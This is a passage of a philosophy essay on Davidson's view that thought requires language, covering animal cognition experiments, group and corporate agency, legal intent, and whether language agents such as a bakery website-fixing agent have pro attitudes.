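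Strasser and Wilby find the resulting divide implausible. Infants become adults, and our species evolved from simpler animals. If there is nothing between having no attitudes and having a whole integrated system of them, both changes must involve a sudden leap. They add that infants and some animals already seem to do things together with others. A defender of Davidson could reply that a gradual process can lead to something that doesn't come in degrees. Learning to ride a bicycle takes weeks, yet there may be a first time that a child rides one. Even so, it would be useful to have a way to describe the stages before that.

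In her short book *Agency* (2026), Elisabeth Pacherie criticises philosophers for usually taking human intentional action as their model, because this makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. A spider's walk across a table, for example, gets described by what it lacks. Pacherie asks what minimal conditions simpler kinds of behaviour must meet to count as agency. Strasser and Wilby place her among several philosophers who think that some abilities for acting with others need only representations that have content, not a rich system of connected attitudes.

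Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, goes further and argues that animals can have reasons of their own. She thinks explaining how an animal's nervous system works is different from making sense of what the animal itself does, much as it is for people. But an animal's reasons may be tied to particular contexts. A monkey might reliably infer which of two others is dominant but be unable to make the same kind of inference about food. On this view, the monkey has a reason to defer to the dominant one even though it lacks the general concepts that Davidson required.

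Strasser and Wilby apply the idea of a middle position to machines. They think the design stance attributes too little to certain artificial systems, such as social robots that learn and respond to social cues, because these systems behave in rational patterns within their domain. The intentional stance attributes too much, because the patterns break down outside that domain. It also leads many people to think the system is morally responsible, though it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down during an important task. Strasser and Wilby therefore propose an *AI-stance* for systems that take part in joint actions with people. In this stance, the system contributes to a shared goal with only minimal agency, and the human partner bears more of the responsibility.

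The two reasons for this new stance are not equally good. As Strasser and Wilby acknowledge, Dennett never thought that treating something as rational makes it morally responsible. And a system that behaves rationally only within a narrow domain might just have few beliefs and desires, like the improved thermostat. Their argument from narrow domains is also weaker when applied to language models, which people use for a very wide range of tasks. But they don't need that argument for their central suggestion that we can work toward a goal with something without treating it as either a hammer or a colleague.

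### A board of three directors

Companies are a different kind of intermediate case, because they consist of people who have pro attitudes. When someone says that a company wants to expand into Brazil, they might mean only that its directors want to. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this can't always be what we mean.

Suppose three directors are deciding whether to fit a guard to a machine. They agree that the company should fit one if, and only if, the machine is dangerous and the guard would work.

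| | Is the machine dangerous? | Would the guard work? | Should we fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's view is consistent. The company would hold that the machine is dangerous, that the guard would work, and that it should not fit the guard. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can always give complete and consistent answers if it must work whatever the members think, give every member equal weight, and treat every question in the same way.

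A company that needs a consistent policy must therefore give something up. It might vote only on the first two questions and let the answer to the third follow from them. It would then fit the guard, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. For List and Pettit, an agent represents its surroundings, has motivations, and acts on them in light of its representations. They conclude that a well-organised company can be an agent with attitudes of its own.

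One might object that the directors' own attitudes still explain everything, much as the engineers' attitudes explain the missile. Each director votes for her own reasons and follows the procedure because she wants to. This is true, but we can't tell what the company will do just by asking how many directors want the guard. We would have to know how each director answered the earlier questions and how the company combines their answers, and many other combinations of answers would have led to the same decision. This resembles Dennett's point about the stockbroker, and it supports the claim that the company's policy is a real pattern, but not the claim that the company has a further mental state.

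Davidson might object that List and Pettit's standard for agency is too low. One of their examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, which seems hardly more of an agent than the missile. But companies do much more than the robot. They state their reasons, weigh one aim against another and sometimes admit that they were wrong. This behavior is probably rich enough, so if companies still lack something, it may be that they can do all this only through people who already have beliefs and desires.

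### Intent in law

Courts have attributed intentions to companies for more than a century without settling these questions. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent was never simply a report of what went on in someone's mind. In an American case from 1954, a man named Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

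Under tort law, which covers wrongs people can sue over, someone may count as intending a harm if she knew with substantial certainty that it would result. The electrician who flipped a switch to check the circuit knew that the room would light up, but she had no pro attitude toward lighting it. If lighting the room had been a harm, she could still have counted as intending it under tort law.

American courts sometimes attribute an employee's state of mind to the company and sometimes combine what several employees know, which can give the company knowledge that no single person had. Gervais and Nay call this an explicit legal fiction, meant to hold powerful organisations to account. List and Pettit might say that it is sometimes not a fiction, but combining employees' knowledge is not a good way to find out what a company believes. Suppose one clerk knows that a payment is large and another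 knows that the customer has made ten like it. If nobody connects the two facts, the company is like the man who wants to catch the last post but never puts his want and his belief together.

Gervais and Nay propose treating AI systems in the same spirit. They think the law should treat a system's conduct as intentional when doing so serves a particular legal purpose, whether or not the system really intends anything. They consider legal personhood a separate question and think AI systems should not have it. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies behind the system. Other lawyers, such as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, prefer to describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions.

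Gervais and Nay also report an experiment. They told an AI agent to set up a working server and interfered with its work over fifty trials by removing software it needed, blocking its access to files, creating conflicts over network ports and corrupting its settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never replaced its assigned goal with another, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when the interference was mild, apparently because it abandoned its first approach and started again with a different one.

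The fact that the agent kept the same goal is not very informative by itself, since a missile does too. Its changes of method are more informative because they resemble Romeo's response to the wall, and they give a court some grounds for treating the agent's conduct as purposeful. They don't show that the agent *desired* a working server, and Gervais and Nay don't claim that they do.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to act on AI systems directly, as well as on the people who use them. Someone who asks an AI agent to organise a poetry reading leaves it to make many decisions that nobody reviews, and punishing her may do little to prevent bad decisions. They propose companies that people own and AI systems run. A company that did harm could lose money its AI managers needed for their goals, which would give them an incentive to avoid harm.

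For penalties to deter, the law has to aim them at the right agent. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each is happy as long as *either* of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. How many agents there are then depends on which systems share goals.

Arbel and colleagues say they use words like "want" "in a purely behaviorist sense". They don't claim that an AI system is conscious or that it feels anything when it fails. For them, an agent is something that behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs.

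This avoids any commitment to experience, but the proposal needs more than the kind of goal a missile has, because nobody could deter a missile with a fine. To respond to the threat of a fine, a system has to register that an action will probably cost it money, relate this to its goal, and choose another way of achieving that goal. A dispositional account of desire requires little more than this, so on that account the behaviourist "want" is close to an ordinary one. For Davidson, the system would also need the wider pattern of attitudes needed to understand what a fine is.

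## Davidson's argument that thought requires language

Davidson thought that dogs have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and therefore no pro attitudes. Yet some of what dogs do seems to satisfy C1 and C2, neither of which mentions speech. For example, a terrier that smells a rabbit under a shed tries to squeeze in at the front and, when the gap is too small, runs round and digs at the back. It seems to favour getting at the rabbit, to believe that digging is a way to do so, and to dig because of both.

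Davidson gave at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think" before he wrote "Rational Animals" (1982). He admitted that the title was tendentious, because he argued only that creatures without a language can't think. He also believed, separately, that only human beings have a language. He saw no reason to be less kind to creatures that can't think. He agreed that explaining what dogs do by their beliefs and desires works well and that we have no practical alternative. But he argued that such explanations can be useful and still false, as when someone explains a heat-seeking missile's movements by its beliefs and desires. Since dogs behave in far more varied ways than missiles, he needed a separate argument about dogs.

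The argument appears first in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and more fully in "Rational Animals". One can set it out like this:

1. A creature has desires, intentions or other propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. Beliefs come only in large, connected sets.
3. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
4. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
5. So a creature has desires, intentions or other propositional attitudes only if it has a language.

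The conclusion follows without premise 2, but Davidson uses that premise to support premise 3. He takes having a language to mean being able to express many thoughts and, above all, to interpret what others say. He doesn't claim that thinking is silent talking, or that people can think only what they can put into words.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Davidson points out that if someone says she wants an apple, we can always ask what she wants it for. She would not be satisfied if we pointed to one in a tree and told her it was hers. She wants it to be the case that the apple is in her hand, say, or in her stomach. So her want has the same sort of content as a belief, and it leads her to act only when combined with beliefs about how to get apples.

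One might object that a hungry newborn wants milk without believing anything. A defender of Davidson can reply that the newborn has a need, and an urge to suck, but not yet an attitude that could combine with different beliefs to produce different actions. One might also object that the terrier doesn't need beliefs about the shed, since it can see the gap, but Davidson counts perceiving as a way of believing when he describes primary reasons. It is harder to say whether a creature that perceives in this way must also satisfy the other premises.

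### Barking up the wrong tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. His dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, and it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson (1975), whose version has a squirrel instead of a cat, concedes that it isn't hard to credit the dog with a belief about where the squirrel is.

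By 1982 Davidson was pressing a difficulty about what exactly the dog believes. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree nearby. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree? Does it think that the cat went up the same tree as last time? If Malcolm were chasing the cat, these questions would have answers, because a person can believe one of these things without the other. Davidson says it is hard even to make sense of the questions when they are about the dog.

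It might help to say only that the dog thinks, of the oak, that the cat went up it, without saying how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the oak in some way. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, it needs general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, have leaves and burn. No particular belief is required, but without many such beliefs there is no reason to call the dog's belief a belief about a tree. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, makes the same point about someone who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would not say she believes this unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, drawers open, desks are solid, and so on.

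Davidson thinks that having the concept of a cat involves understanding that one might take something for a cat when it isn't. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees and lions, but he doesn't think this ability is enough to have the concept.

The weakest step in Davidson's argument seems to be the inference from our not knowing how to describe a dog's belief to the dog's not having one. Some descriptions are clearly wrong. Couto (2022) imagines a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, comes home. It seems fair to say that Fido thinks his owner is home, but not that he thinks the President is home, since nothing Fido does depends on who won the election. If so, replacing one description of the man with another can turn a true report of what Fido thinks into a false one, which is Davidson's own test for a propositional attitude.

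A Davidsonian would reply that "owner" is no better than "President", because Fido knows nothing about property. That seems right, but it may show only that English has no good word for the way Fido thinks of the man. We could try "the one who feeds me and smells like this", and test by experiment whether the smell or the feeding matters more. It also isn't obvious that Malcolm's dog has too few connected beliefs. It may expect cats to run when chased, to climb, to smell of cat and to come down eventually. That is a small set by human standards, but Davidson doesn't say how many beliefs are needed.

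Davidson allows that there are borderline cases, but says that the connectedness of beliefs still makes the difference between having some and having none "dramatic". It is hard to see why, because if there is no fixed list of beliefs that a creature needs in order to think about trees, creatures could have more and more of what is needed. Ludwig, who defends Davidson's claim that attitudes come in largely rational patterns, also says that the word "agent" has no precise cutoff. Davidson himself said that these considerations suggest only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

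### A coin in the pocket

Davidson's main argument is about surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you empty the pocket and find none. A loud bang could startle you even if you had no beliefs about bangs, but Davidson thinks being surprised about the coin requires more than a change of belief. You have to notice the contrast between your earlier and present beliefs, and so come to believe that the earlier one was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.

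This shows, at most, that surprise requires the concept of belief. To get premise 3, Davidson adds that having any beliefs requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody can have that stock without being open to surprises of this kind. He isn't claiming that people think about their beliefs all the time, since you can believe that the kettle is on without thinking about that belief.

Malcolm held that a dog can *think* that the cat went up the oak but can't *have the thought* that it did, because only the second involves being aware of one's own awareness. Davidson denied that the dog can do even the first, because he held that to believe something one must understand that one could be mistaken. His *Problems of Rationality* (2004) extends this requirement to concepts in general, so that a creature without the concept of error has no concepts.

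The philosopher Donald Weiss tried to describe a creature that reflects on its beliefs without having a language. Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth, where people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a shiny metal and finds that it won't bend when he hammers it. He tries again, paces about, and then sits staring for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and bends it.

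Davidson complains that Weiss's description of what Arthur does takes for granted that Arthur thinks. But he agrees that the important question is whether Arthur is surprised, and that if he is, he has beliefs. Since Arthur has never communicated with anyone, Davidson's argument implies that he isn't surprised, whatever he does with the metal. Most readers of the story will find this hard to accept. We may just be picturing a person in a dog's body, but then it would be useful to know what Arthur would do differently if he really were surprised.

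### Three concepts of belief

Whether a believer needs the concept of belief depends on what having that concept requires. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies distinguishes three readings of what it is to have the concept and argues that premises 3 and 4 are not both true on any of them.

On the *robust* reading, a creature has the concept of belief only if it understands that others can have false beliefs. Psychologists often test this with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is out. Most children under about four say that Sally will look in the box. But two- and three-year-olds already tell people what they want and where they think the ball is, and hardly anyone doubts that they have wants and beliefs. If they lack the robust concept, premise 3 is false. Some researchers think that infants do have it, because in experiments that don't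 require them to answer questions, they seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. If so, premise 4 is false, since these infants can't speak.

On the deflationary reading, a creature only has to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. This is closer to what Davidson says about surprise, but Roskies argues that infants can grasp this without language. In a study by Karen Wynn (1992), five-month-olds watched someone put a toy behind a screen and then add a second toy. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys respond in similar ways. Roskies concludes that these creatures form an expectation, compare it with what they see, and give priority to what they see.

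The third reading is *intermediate*. It requires the ability to attribute mental states that represent the world, but not everything else the Sally test demands. Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) found that low-ranking chimpanzees prefer to go for food that a dominant chimpanzee can't see, which suggests that they keep track of what others see. If that is enough, the intermediate concept doesn't require language either. If the creature must attribute *beliefs*, perhaps it does require language, but then we need a reason to think that nobody can have beliefs without being able to attribute them to others. Roskies finds no good reason to think so, and thinks that the ability to have beliefs comes before the ability to have beliefs about one's beliefs.

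Davidson has a reasonable answer to the evidence about infants' looking. An infant that looks longer at one toy has registered something unexpected, but so has a car's navigation system when the driver misses a turning and it recalculates the route. In Davidson's terms, the infant may be more startled than surprised, since its looking doesn't show that it thinks it was wrong.

But this answer creates a problem for premise 3. Davidson needs a single sense of "surprise" in which anything with beliefs can be surprised and anything that can be surprised has the concept of belief. If surprise is only disappointed expectation, it seems that any believer can be surprised, but a believer need not have the concept of belief. If surprise includes the thought that one was wrong, it requires the concept of belief, but a creature might have beliefs and correct them without ever being surprised in this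 sense. Roskies makes a similar criticism of the whole argument, that its premises are all true only if the phrase "concept of belief" changes its meaning from one premise to another.

### How one learns that one can be wrong

Davidson gives less support for premise 4. Two people who talk to each other can disagree, and to do so they must be thinking about the same thing and understand that they can't both be right. So people who communicate have the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what either of them believes. To complete the argument, Davidson would have to show that communication is the *only* way to get this idea. He says that he doesn't know how to show this, but that he has no idea how else anyone could get the idea. Instead of a proof, he offers an analogy with triangulation, in which two creatures fix the position of an object by comparing their lines to it.

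Hurley suggests another way to grasp a world independent of us. She thinks this grasp rests most deeply on the world's resistance to our efforts to control what we do. For example, if your eye muscles are paralysed and you try to move your eyes, the room seems to jump. An animal that moves around is constantly learning which changes in what it perceives come from its own movements and which don't, and it can learn this without others.

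A Davidsonian could object that meeting resistance is not the same as understanding that one has made a mistake, since a fly that keeps hitting a window also meets resistance. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Davidson's later account in "The Emergence of Thought", where two creatures learn to connect each other's reactions with things around them. When one sees the other react as it does to snakes, for example, it expects a snake. Davidson says that the possibility of error enters when such an expectation occasionally fails. If a snake's failure to appear can introduce the idea of error, it is not clear why a branch's failure to hold one's weight can't. Other people, unlike branches, can say "no, that isn't a cat", but that helps only a creature that already understands what they say.

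Because Davidson leaves this gap, Couto thinks he was a sceptic. On this reading, he meant to argue only that nobody can ever confirm that creatures without language think, not that they don't. This would make the argument much easier to defend, but it doesn't fit everything he wrote. In "The Emergence of Thought" he says it seems to him that dogs do not have beliefs or any other propositional attitudes, and in "Rational Animals" he says there is no thought without the right complex pattern of behaviour. The sceptical reading is also hard to reconcile with interpretationism, which rules out attitudes that even a fully informed interpreter could never detect.

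### Rats that lose their taste for sugar

Hurley argues that animals can have reasons without general concepts, and thinks philosophers overlook this because they begin with reasons for belief. In her view, an agent must meet two conditions. First, its ends and means must be separable, so that it can pursue one end in different ways as circumstances change, or use one method for different ends. Second, it must be able to make mistakes, as when it tries something that doesn't work and then tries something else. An animal can meet both conditions in a few kinds of situation but not in others, which Hurley describes as having "islands of practical rationality".

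Some behaviour doesn't satisfy the first condition, however purposeful it looks. Suppose a rat has learned to expect food in a certain place and goes there. If an experimenter then makes going there prevent the food from coming, the rat still goes. Its approach is a conditioned response to the place, not a means of getting food.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) tested whether pressing a lever is any different. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received a second kind whatever they did. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the pellets they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free pellets, by making them ill after they ate that kind. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others. They could not have learned to do this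 during the test, since pressing produced no pellets. So it seems they had already learned that pressing produced those pellets, and put this together with no longer wanting them.

Rats don't always work less for a food that has lost its value. In a study Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed a lever less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 carried on much as before, apparently out of habit. Hurley notes that rats also approach a feeding place less often once the food has lost its value, even though this is only a conditioned response. A drop in responding is therefore not enough to show that an action is a means to an end. Better evidence comes from a study by Dickinson and colleagues (1996), in which rats pushed a pole one way for one food and the opposite way for another. When one food lost its value, they pushed less in the direction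 that had produced it. A general reluctance to go near the pole would have affected both directions equally.

A Davidsonian can accept these results without changing premises 3 and 4. Davidson grants that creatures without thoughts can learn in ways that get them more food, and can respond to new things as they did to similar old ones. But the results do challenge the idea that beliefs come only in large sets. The rat has one state that represents what pressing does and another that represents how good the pellets are. Together they affect what it does, much as the belief and the pro attitude do in C1 and C2, yet a rat hardly has a rich network of beliefs about levers. A Davidsonian will say that these states are therefore not beliefs and desires. Hurley can reply that they explain why the rat pressed in the same way that beliefs and desires would, even though the island is very small.

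### Apes, haystacks and boxes

Evidence that animals understand false beliefs threatens Premise 4 more directly. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films. In one film, a person in an ape costume attacks a man and then hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. While the man is away fetching a stick, the attacker leaves. When the man returned, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the attacker. In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 did the equivalent.

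If the apes had looked at random, a split at least as uneven as the first would come up about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as the second about one time in sixty. The apes might also have relied on a simple rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. To test this, Kano and colleagues (2019) let apes explore a barrier that looked solid from a distance. For some apes it was solid, while others found they could see through it up close. All of them then watched a film in which a man was behind such a barrier while someone moved the thing he wanted. The apes that knew the barrier as solid tended to expect the man to search in the wrong place, and the others did not. Since both groups saw the same film, a rule about visible behaviour doesn't easily explain the difference.

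This result is impressive, although it comes from much the same group of researchers, and other laboratories have had trouble repeating similar eye-tracking results with young children. If the apes have the concept of a false belief, premise 4 is false as it stands. A Davidsonian must deny that the apes have this concept, but can accept the eye-tracking data. The apes may be keeping track of what the man has and hasn't seen without any idea of a state that is true or false, and the experiments don't clearly rule this out.

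"Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs" (2025), by Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues, comes closer to Davidson's example of the coin in the pocket. It reports five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda in which chimpanzees looked for food in boxes. A chimpanzee got evidence that the food was in one box and chose it, then got evidence for another box and could choose again. Strong evidence included seeing the food through a window, and weak evidence included hearing something rattle when the experimenter shook the box. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. They also responded when new evidence undermined what they had learned earlier, for example when they were shown that the thing that rattled was a stone.

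Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees were weighing the evidence and not just following the latest clue. If so, the results bear on both of Davidson's disputed premises, because chimpanzees don't talk, and a creature that reconsiders why it chose a box seems to have some idea that its choice could have been a mistake.

A Davidsonian could say that a chimpanzee that finds out about the stone learns only a fact about the box, that its rattle is no sign of food, and can then choose again without thinking about its own beliefs. On this description, the results do not count against premise 4. But the chimpanzee still revises where it takes the food to be in response to reasons, and gives more weight to better ones. If it can do this without the concept of belief, it is harder to see what the concept is needed for, and so harder to defend premise 3.

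### How a child could begin

The argument also has to allow for children learning to think. On Davidson's view, a baby has no wants or beliefs, and an adult has a great many. If people can't acquire attitudes one at a time, and can't have any before language, it is unclear how a baby becomes a thinking adult. A child seems to learn her first language partly because she wants things and notices what people are talking about. If she can't do either until she has a language, she seems unable to start learning one.

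Davidson can avoid the circle because he doesn't think that the first steps in learning a language require thought. In a passage that Couto quotes, a learner makes a sound in a certain situation, and the teacher rewards her if he finds the sound appropriate. The learner then tends to make similar sounds in situations that strike her as similar. This process is purely causal. Davidson says that one could train a mouse with the right vocal cords to say "cheese" without the mouse meaning anything by it. He says that infants first utter words in the same way, and that they would never acquire a language if they didn't.

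Davidson finds it much harder to describe what comes next. We can describe a child's brain or movements without mentioning a mind, and we can describe an adult as believing and wanting things, but he thinks we have no vocabulary for a half-formed mind and may never have one. He comes closest to listing stages when he describes languages of increasing complexity. The simplest has only names and predicates, so it has a limited number of sentences. Adding words like "and" and "not" makes the number unlimited. He thinks that only a language that also has "some" and "all" gives us clear evidence that its speakers are attributing properties to objects, and that a language at this stage has the power we associate with thought.

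Davidson says we need not be dogmatic about where thought begins. A child of eighteen months who holds out her cup and says "juice" has nothing like "some" and "all". Yet she pushes the cup away if it contains water and looks round for the person who usually fills it. It would be very odd to say that she doesn't want juice. Davidson can say that our words for her state are too rich, but they don't seem to be *false* of her, as he thinks they are of the missile.

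So the objection doesn't show that children can't acquire thought on Davidson's account, but it does count against a sharp line between creatures that think and creatures that don't, which Strasser and Wilby also found implausible. If our vocabulary leaves out the stages between a newborn and a speaker, that may also be why we lack a good description for Malcolm's dog.

### Simple thoughts

Hans-Johann Glock drew roughly this conclusion in "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000). Couto follows Glock in distinguishing *lingualism*, the view that there is no thought without language, from *mentalism*, the view that animals' thoughts differ from ours at most in degree. On an *intermediate position*, animals can have thoughts, but these differ in kind from those of adult humans.

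Glock rejects the argument that believers need the concept of belief. He thinks Davidson's other points, about how finely we distinguish beliefs and how much each depends on others, show only that animals' thoughts must be simple. An animal can have the thoughts that it could express through non-verbal behaviour. We have to report these thoughts in human sentences, which have connections that the animal's behaviour doesn't support, so our reports never quite fit.

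Davidson similarly says that when we ascribe attitudes to speechless creatures, we apply a pattern of explanation far stronger than their behaviour requires. He infers that they don't really have the attitudes, whereas Glock infers that they have simpler ones than our words suggest. The experiments fit Glock's conclusion better, since rats and chimpanzees adjust what they do both to how much they value an outcome and to how they could get it. Calling this something other than wanting doesn't seem to change the facts.

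The intermediate position also limits what an animal can want. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog may believe its master is at the door, and asked whether it can also believe he will come the day after tomorrow. Similarly, a dog that jumps up and scratches at the door when it hears a car can want its owner to come in now. But nothing it could do on a Monday would show that it wanted her home by Wednesday rather than Thursday.

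## Whether AI systems have pro attitudes

A dog can do nothing on a Monday to show that it wants its owner home by Wednesday, but a computer program can now easily show something like a desire to meet a deadline. A program asked to have a report ready by Wednesday may write a plan for Monday and Tuesday, follow it, and explain why Thursday would be too late. Such programs are *language agents*, AI systems that use a language model to plan and act, usually with memory and tools. A *language model* is an artificial neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue.

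When Davidson wrote about animals, only humans produced fluent language, so in practice he separated people from everything else. Language agents are fluent too, but they have had no childhood and most have no body. Davidson didn't think fluency was enough for thought. If it were, language agents would be able to want things, even though Malcolm's dog would not. He explained his reasons in two 1990 papers about computers, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation".

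### Dogs, cogs and computers

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which. Davidson simplifies the test by leaving out the woman and asking only whether the thing at the other end is thinking. Suppose it answers in good English and seems to know a lot about the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers, but the thought may be the programmer's. The programmer may have connected words with things, then given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. In that case, the machine doesn't mean anything by its answers, even though they have meaning.

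To find out whether the machine does, the interrogator would have to watch it deal with things they can both observe. Davidson says this takes a three-way interaction among the machine, the interrogator and a world they share, the same triangle as in his argument about language. He objects that Turing's test hides too much of the machine's outward behaviour, whereas some other critics object that the test considers only outward behaviour.

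Davidson also thinks that what a speaker means by a word depends on the speaker's past. Suppose a man says "That's a dog" when he sees a dog, but the only similar animals he has met before are "cogs", which look exactly like dogs. His word "dog" applies to cogs, so he has made a mistake. A computer with a camera might also say "That's a dog" at the right moments because someone programmed it to. If it has never encountered a dog, Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything by the word. He concludes that an artefact can have thoughts only if it has learned from causal interactions with the world, though he admits it is unclear exactly what kind of history is necessary.

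Other differences between people and machines matter less to Davidson. He doesn't mind whether a thinker was born or built, and says he wouldn't change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. He also suggests that the ability to think comes in degrees, as it seems to in a growing child. This is hard to reconcile with the "dramatic" difference he saw between having some beliefs and having none.

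A chess computer of 1990 may in some sense have had the aim of winning, but Davidson argues that to *want* to win, it would have needed to understand what rules and games are, and what winning is in any activity. It would also have needed other desires, because ordinary desires compete with one another, change with experience and fade with repeated frustration. Similarly, a computer that displays the time of a flight from Turin to London doesn't know when the flight leaves if it has no idea what a flight is or where Turin is. Davidson thinks that until a system has much of the basic information that people have, we can say that it contains representations of goals, but not that it has those goals.

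Unlike a chess computer or a dog, a language model can answer questions about flights, Turin and the point of playing games, and it can draw conclusions from the answers. Davidson could still doubt that it understands them, but he could hardly object that it has too little information. On his view, then, whether it has pro attitudes depends mostly on its history.

### Thinking in a vat

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, argues that the lack of a suitable history shows much less than Davidson supposed. He agrees that nobody can think about Socrates without some causal connection to Socrates. But it doesn't follow that something without such connections can't think at all. He imagines a brain in a vat with no suitable connections to the world outside. It couldn't think about Socrates or water, but it could dream, do mathematics, and think that there is a four-legged creature running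 about. To have the concept of a leg, in his view, one needs to know what legs do, and need not have encountered any. A duplicate of Einstein's brain in a vat would surely not be stupid. (Kuczynski doesn't claim that computers think, only that Davidson hasn't shown that they don't.)

Davidson would deny that the brain has the concept of a leg, because he thought that having any concepts requires the idea of error, and that getting this idea requires communicating with others. This objection relies on the weakest step in his argument about animals. But Kuczynski's example may persuade us partly because we imagine a brain like our own, with experiences like ours, and we can't assume this about a computer.

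Kuczynski seems right that an agent can lack contact with some things and still think about others. A language agent that couldn't think about squid might still think about numbers, or want there to be a program that passes a certain test.

### What text and tools can supply

People wrote most of the text that developers use to train language models, and often wrote it because of what they had seen and done. This might give a model an indirect history with those things. People today can talk about Socrates because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, discusses Steffen Koch's proposal that names in a model's output refer in the same way, through the people who wrote the training text. Davidson required only that a thought about squid *somehow* trace back causally to squid, which seems to allow indirect connections like these.

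But such a chain may show only that the *text* refers to Socrates. A photocopy of his biography also refers to him, though the photocopier has no thoughts about him. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this comparison in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and argue that even new text can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. They think the comparison is harder to defend when a model refers to something new, because there is no earlier reference to inherit.

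Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the outputs have no literal meanings, because this would require certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. It would be circular to use this argument to show that models have no pro attitudes, since it assumes that models lack the required intentions, and Davidson counted intentions as pro attitudes.

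Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a *probe*, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. Davidson could accept this and still say that the Othello model only contains representations. The model also isn't a good candidate for wanting to win, because it was trained to predict moves.

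Agents that use tools come closer to meeting Davidson's requirements. Suppose an agent tries to open a file, gets an error message because no such file exists, and tries another name. Its user can look at the same folder and reply, "Not that one, the one from March." The agent and the user are responding to the same files, and the agent can be wrong about them. If developers also train the model on the results of such attempts, it will have learned from dealing with files and with people who correct it. This history is meagre compared with a child's, and it includes no dealings with other things, such as squid. But for files, it may not be much worse than the history of an office worker who uses them every day.

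### Mending an order form

C1 and C2 are easier to apply to a particular case. Suppose Mira runs a bakery, and the order form on its website has been giving customers the wrong collection dates. She gives a language agent access to the site's files and asks it to fix the problem. The agent places a test order for 3 April and gets a confirmation for 4 March. It finds a line of code that reads dates with the month first, changes the line, and places another test order, which is confirmed for the right date.

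The agent's supposed primary reason is:

- **Pro attitude:** It favours actions that make the form give the right date.
- **Belief:** It believes that its action, under the description "changing the date format", will make the form give the right date.

C1 requires a pro attitude toward *actions* that have some property, so the agent must favour actions that lead to a working form. It isn't enough that a working form would count as success. The agent does seem to favour such actions, since it looked for the fault and would presumably have changed the confirmation email instead if the fault had been there.

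C1 also requires a belief about the action under a particular description. Suppose the same line of code also sets the dates on orders to the flour supplier, and the agent's change makes those dates wrong. The agent upset the flour orders by changing the line, but it had no reason to upset them because it did not believe that doing so would help. Likewise, the man who alerted the prowler had no reason to alert him.

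If the second test order also came back with the wrong date, a competent agent would stop treating the date format as the whole problem but would keep trying to correct the form. We can distinguish the belief from the pro attitude because only the belief would change, as in the example of the milk in the fridge.

C2, which says that the pro attitude and belief *cause* the action, is harder to check. The agent may have changed the line only because programmers usually write it the other way, and then produced a plausible explanation. In that case it resembles the man who had a reason to exercise but went because his friends were going. The agent's explanation can't settle this, just as the shoppers' explanations didn't settle why they chose their stockings.

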